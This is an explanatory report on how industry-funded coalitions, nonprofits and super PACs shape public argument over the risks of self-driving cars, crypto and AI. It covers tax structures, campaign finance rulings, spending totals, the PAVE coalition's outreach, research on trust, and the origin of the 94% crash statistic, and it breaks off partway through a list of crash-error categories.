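# Industry-funded coalitions and super PACs: how they shape the perceived risks of self-driving cars, crypto and AI

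## How companies pay for public argument about risk

Companies that sell a technology with disputed dangers often pay for part of the public argument about those dangers. Much of the money goes to separate organisations: associations that lobby, coalitions that call their work education, nonprofits that press for a policy, and political committees that spend on elections. In the United States, the clearest recent examples come from self-driving cars, cryptocurrency (digital tokens that people hold and trade without a bank) and artificial intelligence.

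Super PACs funded by crypto and AI companies, executives and investors spent about $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections, including $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Molly White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $170.5 million from crypto committees and $79 million from AI committees across 171 contests. Most of the crypto money came from Fairshake, a network made up of a lead super PAC and its affiliated committees and nonprofits. AI has two rival networks. Leading the Future is backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First supports stronger AI safeguards, and its best-known donor is OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

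Companies can spend this money to influence voters, legislators or researchers, and success with one group may not bring success with the others. They may try to persuade voters, for example, that a driverless car is safer than a human driver, or that AI does or doesn't need new safety rules.

Super PACs can influence legislators without changing voters' minds about a technology. Fairshake's largest purchase early in the 2024 elections was $10 million of advertising against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate, who lost. The advertisements never mentioned cryptocurrency, according to *Cryptobros United* (2024), a study of the industry's election spending by the watchdog Public Citizen. Fairshake then pledged to spend in Maryland's Democratic Senate primary, and both leading candidates came out with pro-crypto views, though neither had shown much interest before.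 Public Citizen is hostile to the industry and infers the link from the timing, and the candidates may have had other reasons. But White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) also attributes much of these super PACs' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them.

Company influence on researchers is the hardest kind for outsiders to see, because a company files no election report when it funds a university laboratory, shares or withholds data, or brings universities into a coalition as members.

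### Four kinds of organisation

Companies fund trade associations to lobby openly for their shared interests. These associations usually file under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, and lobbying can be their only activity, as the congressional attorney Justin Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Member companies may deduct their dues as a business expense, except the share spent on lobbying or politics.

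An education coalition is a membership body of companies, nonprofits and universities that describes its job as informing the public about a technology, not lobbying for it. Tax law has no category for such coalitions, but they fit most naturally under section 501(c)(3), which covers charities. Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts, and in return the charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely and keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its work. A charity that opts for a numerical test instead can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying before a tax applies. Chung lists nonpartisan research and the discussion of broad social issues among the activities that might not count as lobbying, as long as no specific legislation comes up. A coalition can therefore probably tell the public all year that a technology will save lives without legally lobbying.

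An advocacy nonprofit usually files under section 501(c)(4). The IRS lets it lobby as its primary activity and campaign for or against candidates as long as campaigning isn't its primary activity. The threshold for "primary" is unclear, but the usual reading is half of spending, according to *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, received a record number of comments and never finalized the rules. Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on new ones.

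| Vehicle | Who may fund it | What it may do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association, usually 501(c)(6) | Member companies, in any amount | Lobby without limit; campaign, if that is not its primary activity | A yearly tax return with totals; no donor names |
| Education coalition, often 501(c)(3) | Companies, foundations and individuals, who can usually deduct the gift | Inform the public; lobby a little; never campaign | A yearly tax return. The IRS receives the names of large donors, but the public generally does not |
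| Advocacy nonprofit, usually 501(c)(4) | Companies and individuals, in any amount | Lobby without limit; campaign, if that is not its primary activity | A yearly tax return with totals; no donor names. Reports to the election regulator on some advertising |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and other committees, in any amount; no foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks | Spend without limit for or against candidates; no gifts to candidates and no coordination | Regular public reports that name donors and list spending |

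### Citizens United and SpeechNow

Super PACs exist because of two court rulings in 2010. Before then, federal law barred companies and unions from spending their own funds to support or oppose candidates. A company could set up an ordinary political action committee (PAC), but it could ask only its shareholders, executives, managers and their families for donations, and no individual could give the PAC more than $5,000 a year.

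In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on corporate independent expenditures, meaning money spent to elect or defeat a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) traces the Court's reasoning to an earlier case, *Buckley v. Valeo*. Under that reasoning, an advertisement is worth less to a candidate who has no hand in it, so it is a poor way to pay for a favour. The Court therefore held that independent spending does not corrupt, which removed the government's main reason for limiting it.

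The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, then ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that Congress may not cap gifts to groups that only spend independently of candidates. The court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts that fund it cannot either. A company still may not give to a candidate from its own funds, but it may give any amount to a committee that spends independently on that candidate's race.

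The legal framework for outside spending rests on the premise that uncoordinated spending buys no favours. The Maryland primary casts doubt on this. Nobody made a deal, yet on Public Citizen's account two Senate candidates moved towards a donor's position in response to a pledge alone. Defenders of the rulings can answer that the Court was concerned with bargains, and that politicians routinely adjust to organised interests. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against big money in politics, takes the opposite view in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It wants the framework overturned or, failing that, fuller disclosure and better enforcement of the rule that outside spending be independent.

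*SpeechNow* is the less secure of the two rulings because it comes from an appeals court. Maine has capped contributions to super PACs despite the ruling, and a federal appeals court in Boston heard arguments over the caps in July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). The Supreme Court, meanwhile, has loosened campaign finance law further. In June, its conservative justices struck down limits that Congress had set on party spending in federal elections (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on party spending in federal elections*).

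### One dollar, from company to advertisement

A company can give money directly to a super PAC, which then names the company in its next filing. By spring 2024, the crypto exchange Coinbase had given $23.5 million to Fairshake and its affiliates. Public Citizen found that more than half of the $102 million in those committees came directly from corporations.

A company might prefer an indirect route because it wants to keep its name out of the filing or because it holds government contracts. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC* lists federal contractors among the donors a super PAC must refuse. A contractor's officers and employees may still give from their personal assets, as the FEC explains elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated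 $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

On the longer route, a company's money goes first to an advocacy nonprofit. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network. The gift is public knowledge because Anthropic announced it. According to Brad Carson, a former congressman and one of its leaders, the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash by April. Axios could not identify any other donor (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

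The nonprofit can then give money to a super PAC. Public First Action gave $50,000 to Defending Our Values, the network's Republican-leaning super PAC. The super PAC has to report the gift, but it lists the nonprofit as the donor, so the public record doesn't show who gave the nonprofit the money.

The super PAC can then pay an affiliate to buy the advertisement. Leading the Future does this on a much larger scale. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in the group's filings that it sent $10 million each to Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican one, in the second quarter of 2026. Federal law requires the advertisement to name its sponsor, so a voter in a Democratic primary sees the name "Think Big" but not Andreessen Horowitz or OpenAI.

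Anthropic says the nonprofit does not pass its money on to other groups. The company told the newsletter Transformer that it had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections, but disclosed this only when asked about the ban on contractors' contributions. Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be spent on electing any candidate.

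That restriction is real but has gaps. A 501(c)(4) can campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, so $40 million of education spending lets it put more of other donors' money into campaigns. The line between education and campaigning is also blurry. Public First Action ran advertisements telling viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisements did not tell anyone how to vote, the tax rules may not treat them as political activity.

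Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can do the same. If its issue advertisements avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it generally has to file only a yearly tax return (NOTUS, 2026). However, nonprofits must report "electioneering communications" to the FEC. These are broadcast, cable and satellite advertisements that name a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The definition does not cover online advertising.

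### Committed, raised and spent

Super PAC networks and their critics use three different totals for the same money. "Committed" money has been promised, and no public form records the promise. "Raised" money has reached a committee's account. "Spent" should mean independent expenditures, but people also use it for any money that leaves the account, including transfers to an affiliate.

Leading the Future announced that it, its affiliates and its nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The super PAC's filing for the year, Leading the Future (2026), shows that it raised $50.3 million, paid out $11.0 million and had $39.3 million left. Its two affiliates held about $10 million more. The super PAC reports therefore don't cover about $20 million of the announced cash, which was presumably held by the nonprofits. As for the rest of the $125 million,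 Sludge's *Crypto, AI and AIPAC set up to smash super PAC spending records* (2026) noted that the group was advertising pledges far beyond its balance, which the article put at $50 million, roughly what the super PAC had raised.

A super PAC's spending total can be misleading because it may include transfers to affiliated groups. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that by the end of March 2026 Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million and spent $24.4 million, but had made no independent expenditures. At least $10 million of the money spent had gone to its affiliates Think Big and American Mission. Adding the affiliates' receipts to Leading the Future's counts that money twice. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* (2026) lists transfers in a separate column.

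The combined totals for crypto and AI also overlap. In June 2026, Citation Needed's *Money flow* showed that donors from the two industries had given $387.1 million, of which $215.8 million went to the super PACs on its list and $171.3 million to candidates, parties and other committees. The super PACs also received $96.1 million from other contributors, for total receipts of $311.9 million, and had spent $91.6 million on races. Adding donations, receipts and spending counts some money more than once and gives $790.6 million, about twice what the industries' donors gave.

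By October the three figures had grown to $526.6 million, $352.2 million and $182.6 million, and White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that they "aren't additive". Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* is less careful. It describes crypto, AI, Big Tech and betting corporations as "spending" $294 million on the 2026 elections, but that is the amount companies gave to super PACs.

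Crypto committees spent about $170 million of roughly $260 million in 2026, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). If the committees influence politicians partly through fear, the remaining $90 million or so also matters, because it can still worry those who face an election in 2028.

### From a car coalition to AI super PACs

- 2016: Ford, Google, Lyft, Uber and Volvo found the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, a trade association.
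- 2019: Car makers, technology companies and nonprofits launch Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), an education coalition.
- 2023: Crypto companies and investors set up Fairshake, with one affiliate for each party.
- 2025: Leading the Future launches in August, and Public First follows later in the year.

The AI super PAC Leading the Future is closely related to Fairshake, its crypto counterpart. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that Leading the Future's founders hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to the crypto network, and Josh Vlasto, a strategist who was Fairshake's spokesman, became one of Leading the Future's leaders. The car companies instead set up groups to lobby and provide information, and did not build a super PAC on this scale.

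### Who counts the money

Most of the dollar figures in the press come from a few trackers that work from the same FEC filings. Fortune took its post-election totals from Tech Influence Watch, and Public Citizen built its 2024 tables on data from OpenSecrets. Because the trackers share a source, their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. They differ mainly in whom they classify as "crypto" or "AI" and in their wording.

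White, a software engineer and writer, runs Tech Influence Watch with funding from readers and openly criticises both industries' political spending. The site grew out of an earlier tracker called Follow the Crypto. Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group funded by members and foundations, and it refuses corporate money. It campaigns to overturn *Citizens United* and uses phrases like "corporate supremacist" in that campaign. OpenSecrets is a nonpartisan research group funded by foundations, individual donors and data sales. It favours disclosure and takes no side on crypto or AI.

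Transformer uncovered the restriction on Anthropic's gift and concluded that Public First might be a "paper tiger", though its own funding would suggest more sympathy for Public First than for Leading the Future. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit whose funders include philanthropies that also pay for AI safety work. It calls candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards "pro-safety", the label they would prefer.

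## Education and lobbying coalitions for self-driving cars

Companies that build self-driving cars argue their case in the United States mainly through two groups. Their trade association lobbies for rules that would let the cars onto more roads. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), an education coalition, runs workshops, demonstrations and polls. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, helped found both.

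### The trade association

Ford, Google, Lyft, Uber and Volvo announced the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets in April 2016. They hired David Strickland as counsel and spokesperson. He had previously headed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards. In Fortune's *These Major Players Are Uniting for Coalition on Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Strickland asked for a single set of federal standards.

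Strickland described the coalition's plans in an interview for BuzzFeed News' *What Does The Autonomous Car Super-Lobby Want From U.S. Regulators?* It would lobby NHTSA, his old agency, either to read its existing rules flexibly or to create a new category for vehicles that need no human control and perhaps no steering wheel. It would also lobby the states, which license drivers and police traffic, to prevent conflicting local laws. Crypto and AI companies now also argue against a patchwork of local laws. The coalition's main argument was safety, and Strickland cited the often-repeated figure that human error plays some part in 94% of crashes.

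Strickland also said that the US does not regulate new vehicle technology before it reaches the market, so detailed safety rules would come after the cars. This is a fair description of American practice, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it also suits companies that want to launch a car. Nothing suggests that Strickland broke any rule by taking the job, and former officials often take such jobs. But the companies gained a lobbyist who knew which of the agency's standards were flexible and whom reporters could introduce as the country's former top car safety regulator.

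The coalition stayed small for years. Its tax returns, on ProPublica's *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association* page, show revenue of $315,000 in 2016 and $898,330 in 2021. In January 2022 it renamed itself the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), and a press release in Future Transport News, *Leading Trade Association for Autonomous Vehicles Unveils New Brand*, presented it as the industry's unified voice. Tangermann, in *Automotive Lobbying Group Abandons the Term "Self-Driving"*, thought the companies probably wanted to distance themselves from Tesla, which was marketing a system as "Full Self-Driving". The association hired its first salaried chief executive, Jeff Farrah, that October, and its revenue reached $2.2 million by 2023.

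Its main request has hardly changed in ten years. Farrah (2026), in *Hit the Road, Mac*, asked the Senate commerce committee to include a comprehensive federal framework for autonomous vehicles in this year's transport bill.

### How PAVE works

PAVE launched in January 2019 at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas. Smart Cities Dive (2019) listed 25 founding members, 16 of them companies, including General Motors, Toyota, Intel and Waymo. The other nine included the National Federation of the Blind, the National Council on Aging, the motoring federation AAA and the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that works to prevent accidental deaths. The National Safety Council and Audi of America became the first co-chairs, and the safety council's president, Deborah Hersman, spoke for the coalition at the launch.

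These nonprofits have their own reasons to join. Blind people, for example, would benefit more than almost anyone else from a car that needs no driver. But at its launch, PAVE described its members as sharing a belief in the technology's potential, so a safety group that doubted that potential would have had no obvious place in PAVE.

PAVE has since added universities and public agencies, and about 60 institutions now sit on its academic and public-sector advisory councils. The UNC Highway Safety Research Center, one of whose researchers joined, says the academics advise PAVE on the technology and help with polling and public campaigns.

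The coalition also shows people the vehicles in person. In April 2025 it held a demonstration day in Baton Rouge with Louisiana's transport department, where Waymo and the driverless truck company Kodiak showed their vehicles. More than 300 guests came, including state lawmakers.

PAVE also runs classes for officials. Its annual report for 2025 describes an "AV Academy" for Georgia legislators, which it ran with the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association (PAVE, 2026). A week later it held a workshop for congressional staff with the same association, the law firm K&L Gates and the US Chamber of Commerce. Many of the staff said they knew little about autonomous vehicles, and PAVE members sat on the workshop's panels, including one on regulation. PAVE planned a certificate programme for congressional staff in 2026, and its executive director, Tara Andringa, linked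 the timing to Congress moving closer to legislation.

PAVE also publishes polls, a podcast and online panels. Its essay contest for Texas high-school students, with scholarship money from Aurora, STEER and Volkswagen's self-driving unit, drew more than 380 entries in 2025.

PAVE's effort to educate the American public is tiny. By the end of 2025, its panels had about 48,000 views on YouTube, or roughly 360 for each of the 134 panels it had held. Reaching a room full of congressional staff probably matters more than all of those views. The report counts registrations, downloads and followers but doesn't measure what people learned, so it is impossible to tell whether the staff or anyone else came away better informed.

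### Budgets, dues and board seats

PAVE is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it may do only limited lobbying. Cause IQ's *Partners for Automated Vehicle Education* page has its 2023 tax data, which readers can compare with the association's return for that year.

| 2023 | Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association | PAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Tax status | Trade association | Charity |
| Revenue | $2,205,492 | $528,929 |
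| Expenses | $2,006,826 | $739,495 |
| Pay of chief executive or executive director | $430,329 | $215,771 |

Contributions supplied all of PAVE's revenue, and most of them are presumably membership dues. A brochure from PAVE Europe (2024), the sister organisation in Brussels, lists prices that also cover the North American chapter. A company pays $35,000 for a board seat or $12,000 for ordinary membership. Nonprofits and start-ups pay $12,000 and $3,000. At those prices, about fifteen corporate board seats would account for all of PAVE's 2023 revenue.

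PAVE spent about $211,000 more than it received that year and finished with less than $200,000 in assets, so it has reason to avoid annoying its larger members. Outsiders also have limited means of checking its finances. Charity Navigator's rating page, *Partners for Automated Vehicle Education Inc*, marks it down for having no audited financial statements and for not posting its tax return on its website.

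The 2025 board had 17 members. Nine were companies, including Waymo, Aurora, Amazon and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox. Three were trade associations, and one was the law firm K&L Gates. The other four were AAA, the National Federation of the Blind, the United Spinal Association and Securing America's Future Energy. The National Safety Council, one of the first co-chairs, no longer had a seat. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter vehicle rules, had no seat either, and no trade union had one.

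PAVE and AVIA seem to share people as well as funders. PAVE's 2023 data lists Melissa Wade as secretary, and AVIA's 2024 return lists the same name as chairman.

### Where education turns into advocacy

On its website, PAVE calls its goal "purely educational" and adds that it doesn't advocate for particular technologies or specific public policies.

In December 2023, PAVE and AVIA signed a joint letter to the transport secretary, Pete Buttigieg, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published as *Coalition letter to USDOT on AVs* (2023). The signatories urged the department to move quickly on a proposed rule for AV STEP, a programme that could speed the deployment of vehicles whose designs need exemptions from federal safety standards. They wrote that autonomous vehicles will reduce crashes and deaths by eliminating human errors such as drunk or distracted driving, and warned about competition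 from China.

The letter contradicts PAVE's description of itself by endorsing a public policy. It probably doesn't break the tax rules, because those count only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, and this was a request to a government department about a regulation. In PAVE's defence, AV STEP would also have given NHTSA more safety data, and one letter in several years is not a lobbying campaign. But PAVE's name was useful on the letter because PAVE is supposed to be neutral.

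The list of signatories also makes support look broader than it was. Eighteen organisations signed, including PAVE and five groups that sat on its 2025 board, so a reader who counted names would have counted those five twice. The five groups were the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the Consumer Technology Association, the National Federation of the Blind, Securing America's Future Energy and the United Spinal Association.

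PAVE's European arm, PAVE Europe, is more open about this. It promises "a neutral focus" on driverless technology but lists supporting advocacy and accelerating adoption among the benefits of membership. One of its stated objectives is to address users' concerns to maximise adoption, a goal that a neutral educator would have no reason to pursue. Its board includes people from Waymo and from Mobileye, which makes self-driving systems.

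In 2020, PAVE also publicly disputed an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent.

### The British version

In Britain, a government unit that promotes self-driving vehicles, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, had the University of Warwick set up the coalition PAVE UK in 2024. The group's brochure, *Learn, Communicate and Engage with Automated Vehicles* (2024), names two government departments among the founding members and describes its vision as "enabling public trust and acceptance". The brochure lists policy advocacy as one of PAVE UK's programmes and offers members a chance to influence it. At the time, Parliament was considering the Automated Vehicles Bill.

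Companies joined PAVE UK two years later. Wayve, a British self-driving company, became a member in May 2026 along with Nissan and Uber, according to the University of Warwick's *Wayve, Nissan and Uber join forces with PAVE UK* (2026). Wayve and Uber planned to put autonomous vehicles on London's streets that year. Within a month, PAVE UK published a draft charter on introducing the vehicles responsibly, with six principles including safety, transparency and local partnership. The University of Warwick's *Charter on responsible introduction of self-driving released* (2026) calls the charter "industry-led" and says that Ashley Feldman, a public policy manager at Wayve, chairs PAVE UK's governance board.

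An employee of a company that wants public permission to run its self-driving cars chairs PAVE UK, the body the government founded to tell the public about them. PAVE UK's advisory board is more varied and includes an independent road safety campaigner, the head of the government unit and a representative of the motor manufacturers' trade body. Its director, Professor Siddartha Khastgir, does not simply repeat its members' views. When Wayve and Uber began supervised rides in September, he welcomed the news but said that companies shouldn't just turn up in London and deploy (University of Warwick, *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides*, 2026). In October 2025, PAVE UK also gave a platform to Missy Cummings, an American engineering professor known for doubting the industry's claims.

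### Does information change trust?

The coalitions assume that people distrust driverless cars because they don't understand them. On recent evidence, understanding and trust don't move together much.

JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), a survey of 2,898 vehicle owners conducted with an MIT research consortium, found that the share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, while the company's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles stayed at 39 out of 100. Bryan Reimer, the project's MIT researcher, said that the vehicles need more than engineering progress, bigger pilots or public education, and called for transparent performance data and clear accountability. Carmakers and suppliers help fund the consortium, and Reimer has been a guest on PAVE's podcast, so he is not an opponent of the industry.

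The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* tracked opinion from 2018 to 2020 and found that people's self-reported understanding barely changed while their attitudes became more positive.

Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that 73% of American drivers in AAA's survey were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in the previous survey. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, two months before the article. In January 2025, 61% were afraid, down from 66% a year earlier, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who would trust such a vehicle rose from 9% to 13%. Fear in 2025 was therefore about the same as before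 the Tempe crash, since a two-point difference is within sampling error for a sample of roughly 1,000.

PAVE's first six years fall within that period. This is weak evidence against PAVE, whose budget could never have moved national opinion by itself. After its own 2020 poll, PAVE said that mistrust seemed to come from a lack of knowledge and exposure, not from particular incidents such as the Tempe crash. The ten-point jump in AAA's numbers in 2018 is a bigger problem for this theory, because it suggests that incidents matter quite a lot.

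That poll also shows how a sponsor can choose what to stress. SurveyUSA asked 1,200 adults what would make them trust the vehicles more. PAVE reported that 60% said a better understanding of how the technology worked and 58% said a ride, and concluded that "education and outreach are the keys to improving trust". But 54% said they would trust the vehicles more if each had to win government approval, as a human driver must to get a licence. PAVE published this number further down and left it out of the headline. All three figures are people's guesses about how they would feel, which are a poor substitute for measuring their feelings afterwards.

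Two experiments found that negative information made people less willing to ride in driverless vehicles, but they disagreed about positive information. In *The effects of positive and negative information on consumers’ willingness to ride*, positive information made participants more willing to ride. The Policy Lab at Brown University ran a similar test in its surveys about a driverless shuttle in Rhode Island, described in *Will you let a robot give you a ride?*, and found that positive press coverage had no effect on interest in a ride. If negative information does have the more reliable effect, a coalition that spends its money on good news is in a weak position after a crash.

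### Does a ride change trust?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the cars than people who haven't. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Among past riders, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Overall, 71% would be uncomfortable. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March and used a looser measure that also counted people who were "somewhat" comfortable. By that measure, 72% of past riders were comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of the rest.

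Those gaps may largely have existed before anyone took a ride, because people who distrust driverless taxis tend not to hail them. Batur and Pendyala's riders were also an unusual group. Of people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. Among people aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older. More education, younger age and higher income were also each associated with greater comfort.

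Studies that question the same people before and after a ride address part of this problem. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, a small group of older adults rated their trust at 7.1 out of 10 before a series of autonomous journeys and 9.2 afterwards. Their trust stayed above 9 even after the vehicle made an unexpected stop. This is evidence that a ride can increase trust, but these volunteers already had fairly high trust, while most Americans would refuse the ride. The increase may also not last, since they gave the later rating at the end of the trip. Volunteers can also be unusually well educated. Of the 85 older people who rode a rural shuttle for *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, 71 had a college or graduate degree.

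A better test would offer free rides to a random half of a representative sample, then compare the two halves some months later, including people who turned the offer down.

Findings on trust among established users have the same selection problem. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about driverless taxis already in full operation, about 66% of respondents trusted the technology to be reliable, and more than 76% said seeing more people use the taxis increased their trust. Robotaxi users in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said they became more at ease as they took more rides without trouble. They also said their trust rested partly on government regulation and on testing in stages, with safety operators aboard before the public could ride.

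Hearing about driverless cars or living near them does less to reassure people than riding in one. Waymo runs driverless taxis in Los Angeles, yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed remained sceptical of their safety and that only 5% had recently used one. In Britain, PAVE UK has reached more than 20,000 people since it started in 2024. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, making them the most wary of the eight nationalities surveyed.

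### The case for these coalitions, and against

The best argument for PAVE is that the public is confused about self-driving cars, and that this can be dangerous. In the 2020 poll, 19% of adults thought they could buy a completely driverless vehicle, which nobody could, and another 26% weren't sure. People who owned cars with advanced driver assistance were often worse informed, and 59% of those with remote parking thought they could buy a driverless vehicle. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports a later AAA survey in which 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. Someone who believes that may stop watching the road. Correcting the mistake helps everybody, and companies that build fully driverless vehicles have a commercial reason to do it, since they don't want to be blamed for crashes in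 cars that still need a driver.

PAVE also runs a forum with the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, where competing companies share safety information using a model borrowed from aviation. It has held panels on awkward subjects, such as whether self-driving cars can cope with winter weather.

PAVE wants people to trust the vehicles more, but a public educator should want people to trust them only as much as the evidence justifies, which will sometimes mean less. Companies that pay $35,000 for a board seat have little reason to help the public conclude that their products aren't ready. Treating doubt as ignorance also overlooks what many doubters want. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and people who had ridden in a driverless car wanted this just as much as people who hadn't. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety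 interprets its own polling similarly. Its president, Cathy Chase, told AI Online that the public was calling for minimum federal safety standards, though her group also has an interest in the issue because it campaigns for those standards.

The objection is strongest where PAVE teaches officials. A consumer who hears only the industry's side can still refuse to ride. In June 2025, while Congress was preparing to write the rules, a congressional aide who knew little about autonomous vehicles learned about their regulation from PAVE's members, at an event the carmakers' trade association helped host.

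## Checking the safety claims for self-driving cars

In June 2017, David Strickland made the self-driving car companies' safety case to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets. Strickland (2017) said that 35,092 Americans had died in motor vehicle crashes in 2015 and that an estimated 94% of all crashes result from driver error. He argued that self-driving vehicles were therefore "very likely to significantly reduce fatal traffic crashes" because they take human error out of driving entirely.

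He also said that Lyft's public goal was for half the rides on its platform to be in self-driving vehicles by 2021, and that Ford intended to have a fully self-driving vehicle in commercial service the same year. Neither company met its target. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company building Ford's system, in 2022. Waymo was the only one of the coalition's five founders to have a driverless service open to the public by 2021.

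The dates mattered because the coalition was asking Congress for a national safety standard to replace differing state laws, and for bills that would let NHTSA exempt more vehicles from existing standards. A legislator who believed that half of Lyft's rides would be driverless within four years had a reason to act quickly. Strickland reported the targets accurately, and a company may launch late because it is careful. But the forecasts came from the companies that would have used the exemptions, and they were wrong by years.

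### Where the 94% came from

Between July 2005 and December 2007, NHTSA investigators went to the scene of 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles, a sample the agency weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, the investigators normally recorded one "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) defines this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact, and it is often the last failure in the chain of causes. Investigators assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 points), to the vehicle in about 2%, and to the surroundings, such as a slick road, in another 2%.

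The same summary warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Suppose a driver on worn tyres takes a badly designed bend slightly too fast in the rain and leaves the road. The tyres, bend, rain and speed all contributed, but an investigator who records only one critical reason will probably choose the speed. Investigators could also miss faults in the vehicles, because they only inspected them from the outside.

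Strickland's testimony treated the last failure before a crash as its cause. Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, his conclusion would not follow from that alone, because self-driving software can also make mistakes.

The regulator made the same error as the companies. Vice reported that NHTSA's own page on automated vehicles called it a "critical and tragic fact" that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error. A resident of Maine also sent the 2015 summary, which gave the 94% figure, to state legislators as evidence against vehicle safety inspections, although the investigators had never inspected the vehicles in detail.

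Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport disasters. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that the 94 percent figure was misleading and that the Transportation Department should stop using it (TTNews, *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). NHTSA removed the figure within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), an interview with her. She objected that using the figure relieved road designers, engineers and regulators of responsibility, and said that "all of the AV people" had used it to promise that their cars would fix the problem.

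In most of the crashes NHTSA surveyed, the last thing to go wrong was something a driver did or failed to do. A machine that never made that mistake would prevent some of these crashes, however bad the road, though the survey can't be used to work out how many. Streetsblog, which favours safer street design, therefore goes too far when it calls the figure a myth.

The argument has outlived the statistic. PAVE and the industry's trade association were still using it in their 2023 letter to the transport secretary.

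### A third of crashes, or 72%?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, tried to estimate how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent. It reviewed more than 5,000 crashes from the NHTSA survey. In every one, at least one vehicle needed towing and someone had called emergency medical services, so Strickland was also wrong to say "all crashes".

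IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) sorts the drivers' errors into five groups:

- Sensing and perceiving: distraction, or seeing a hazard too late.
- Predicting: misjudging a gap or another driver's speed.
- Planning and deciding: driving too fast for the conditions, or following too closely.
- Execution: a wrong or clumsy evasive manoeuvre.
- Incapacitation: drink, drugs, illness or sleep.

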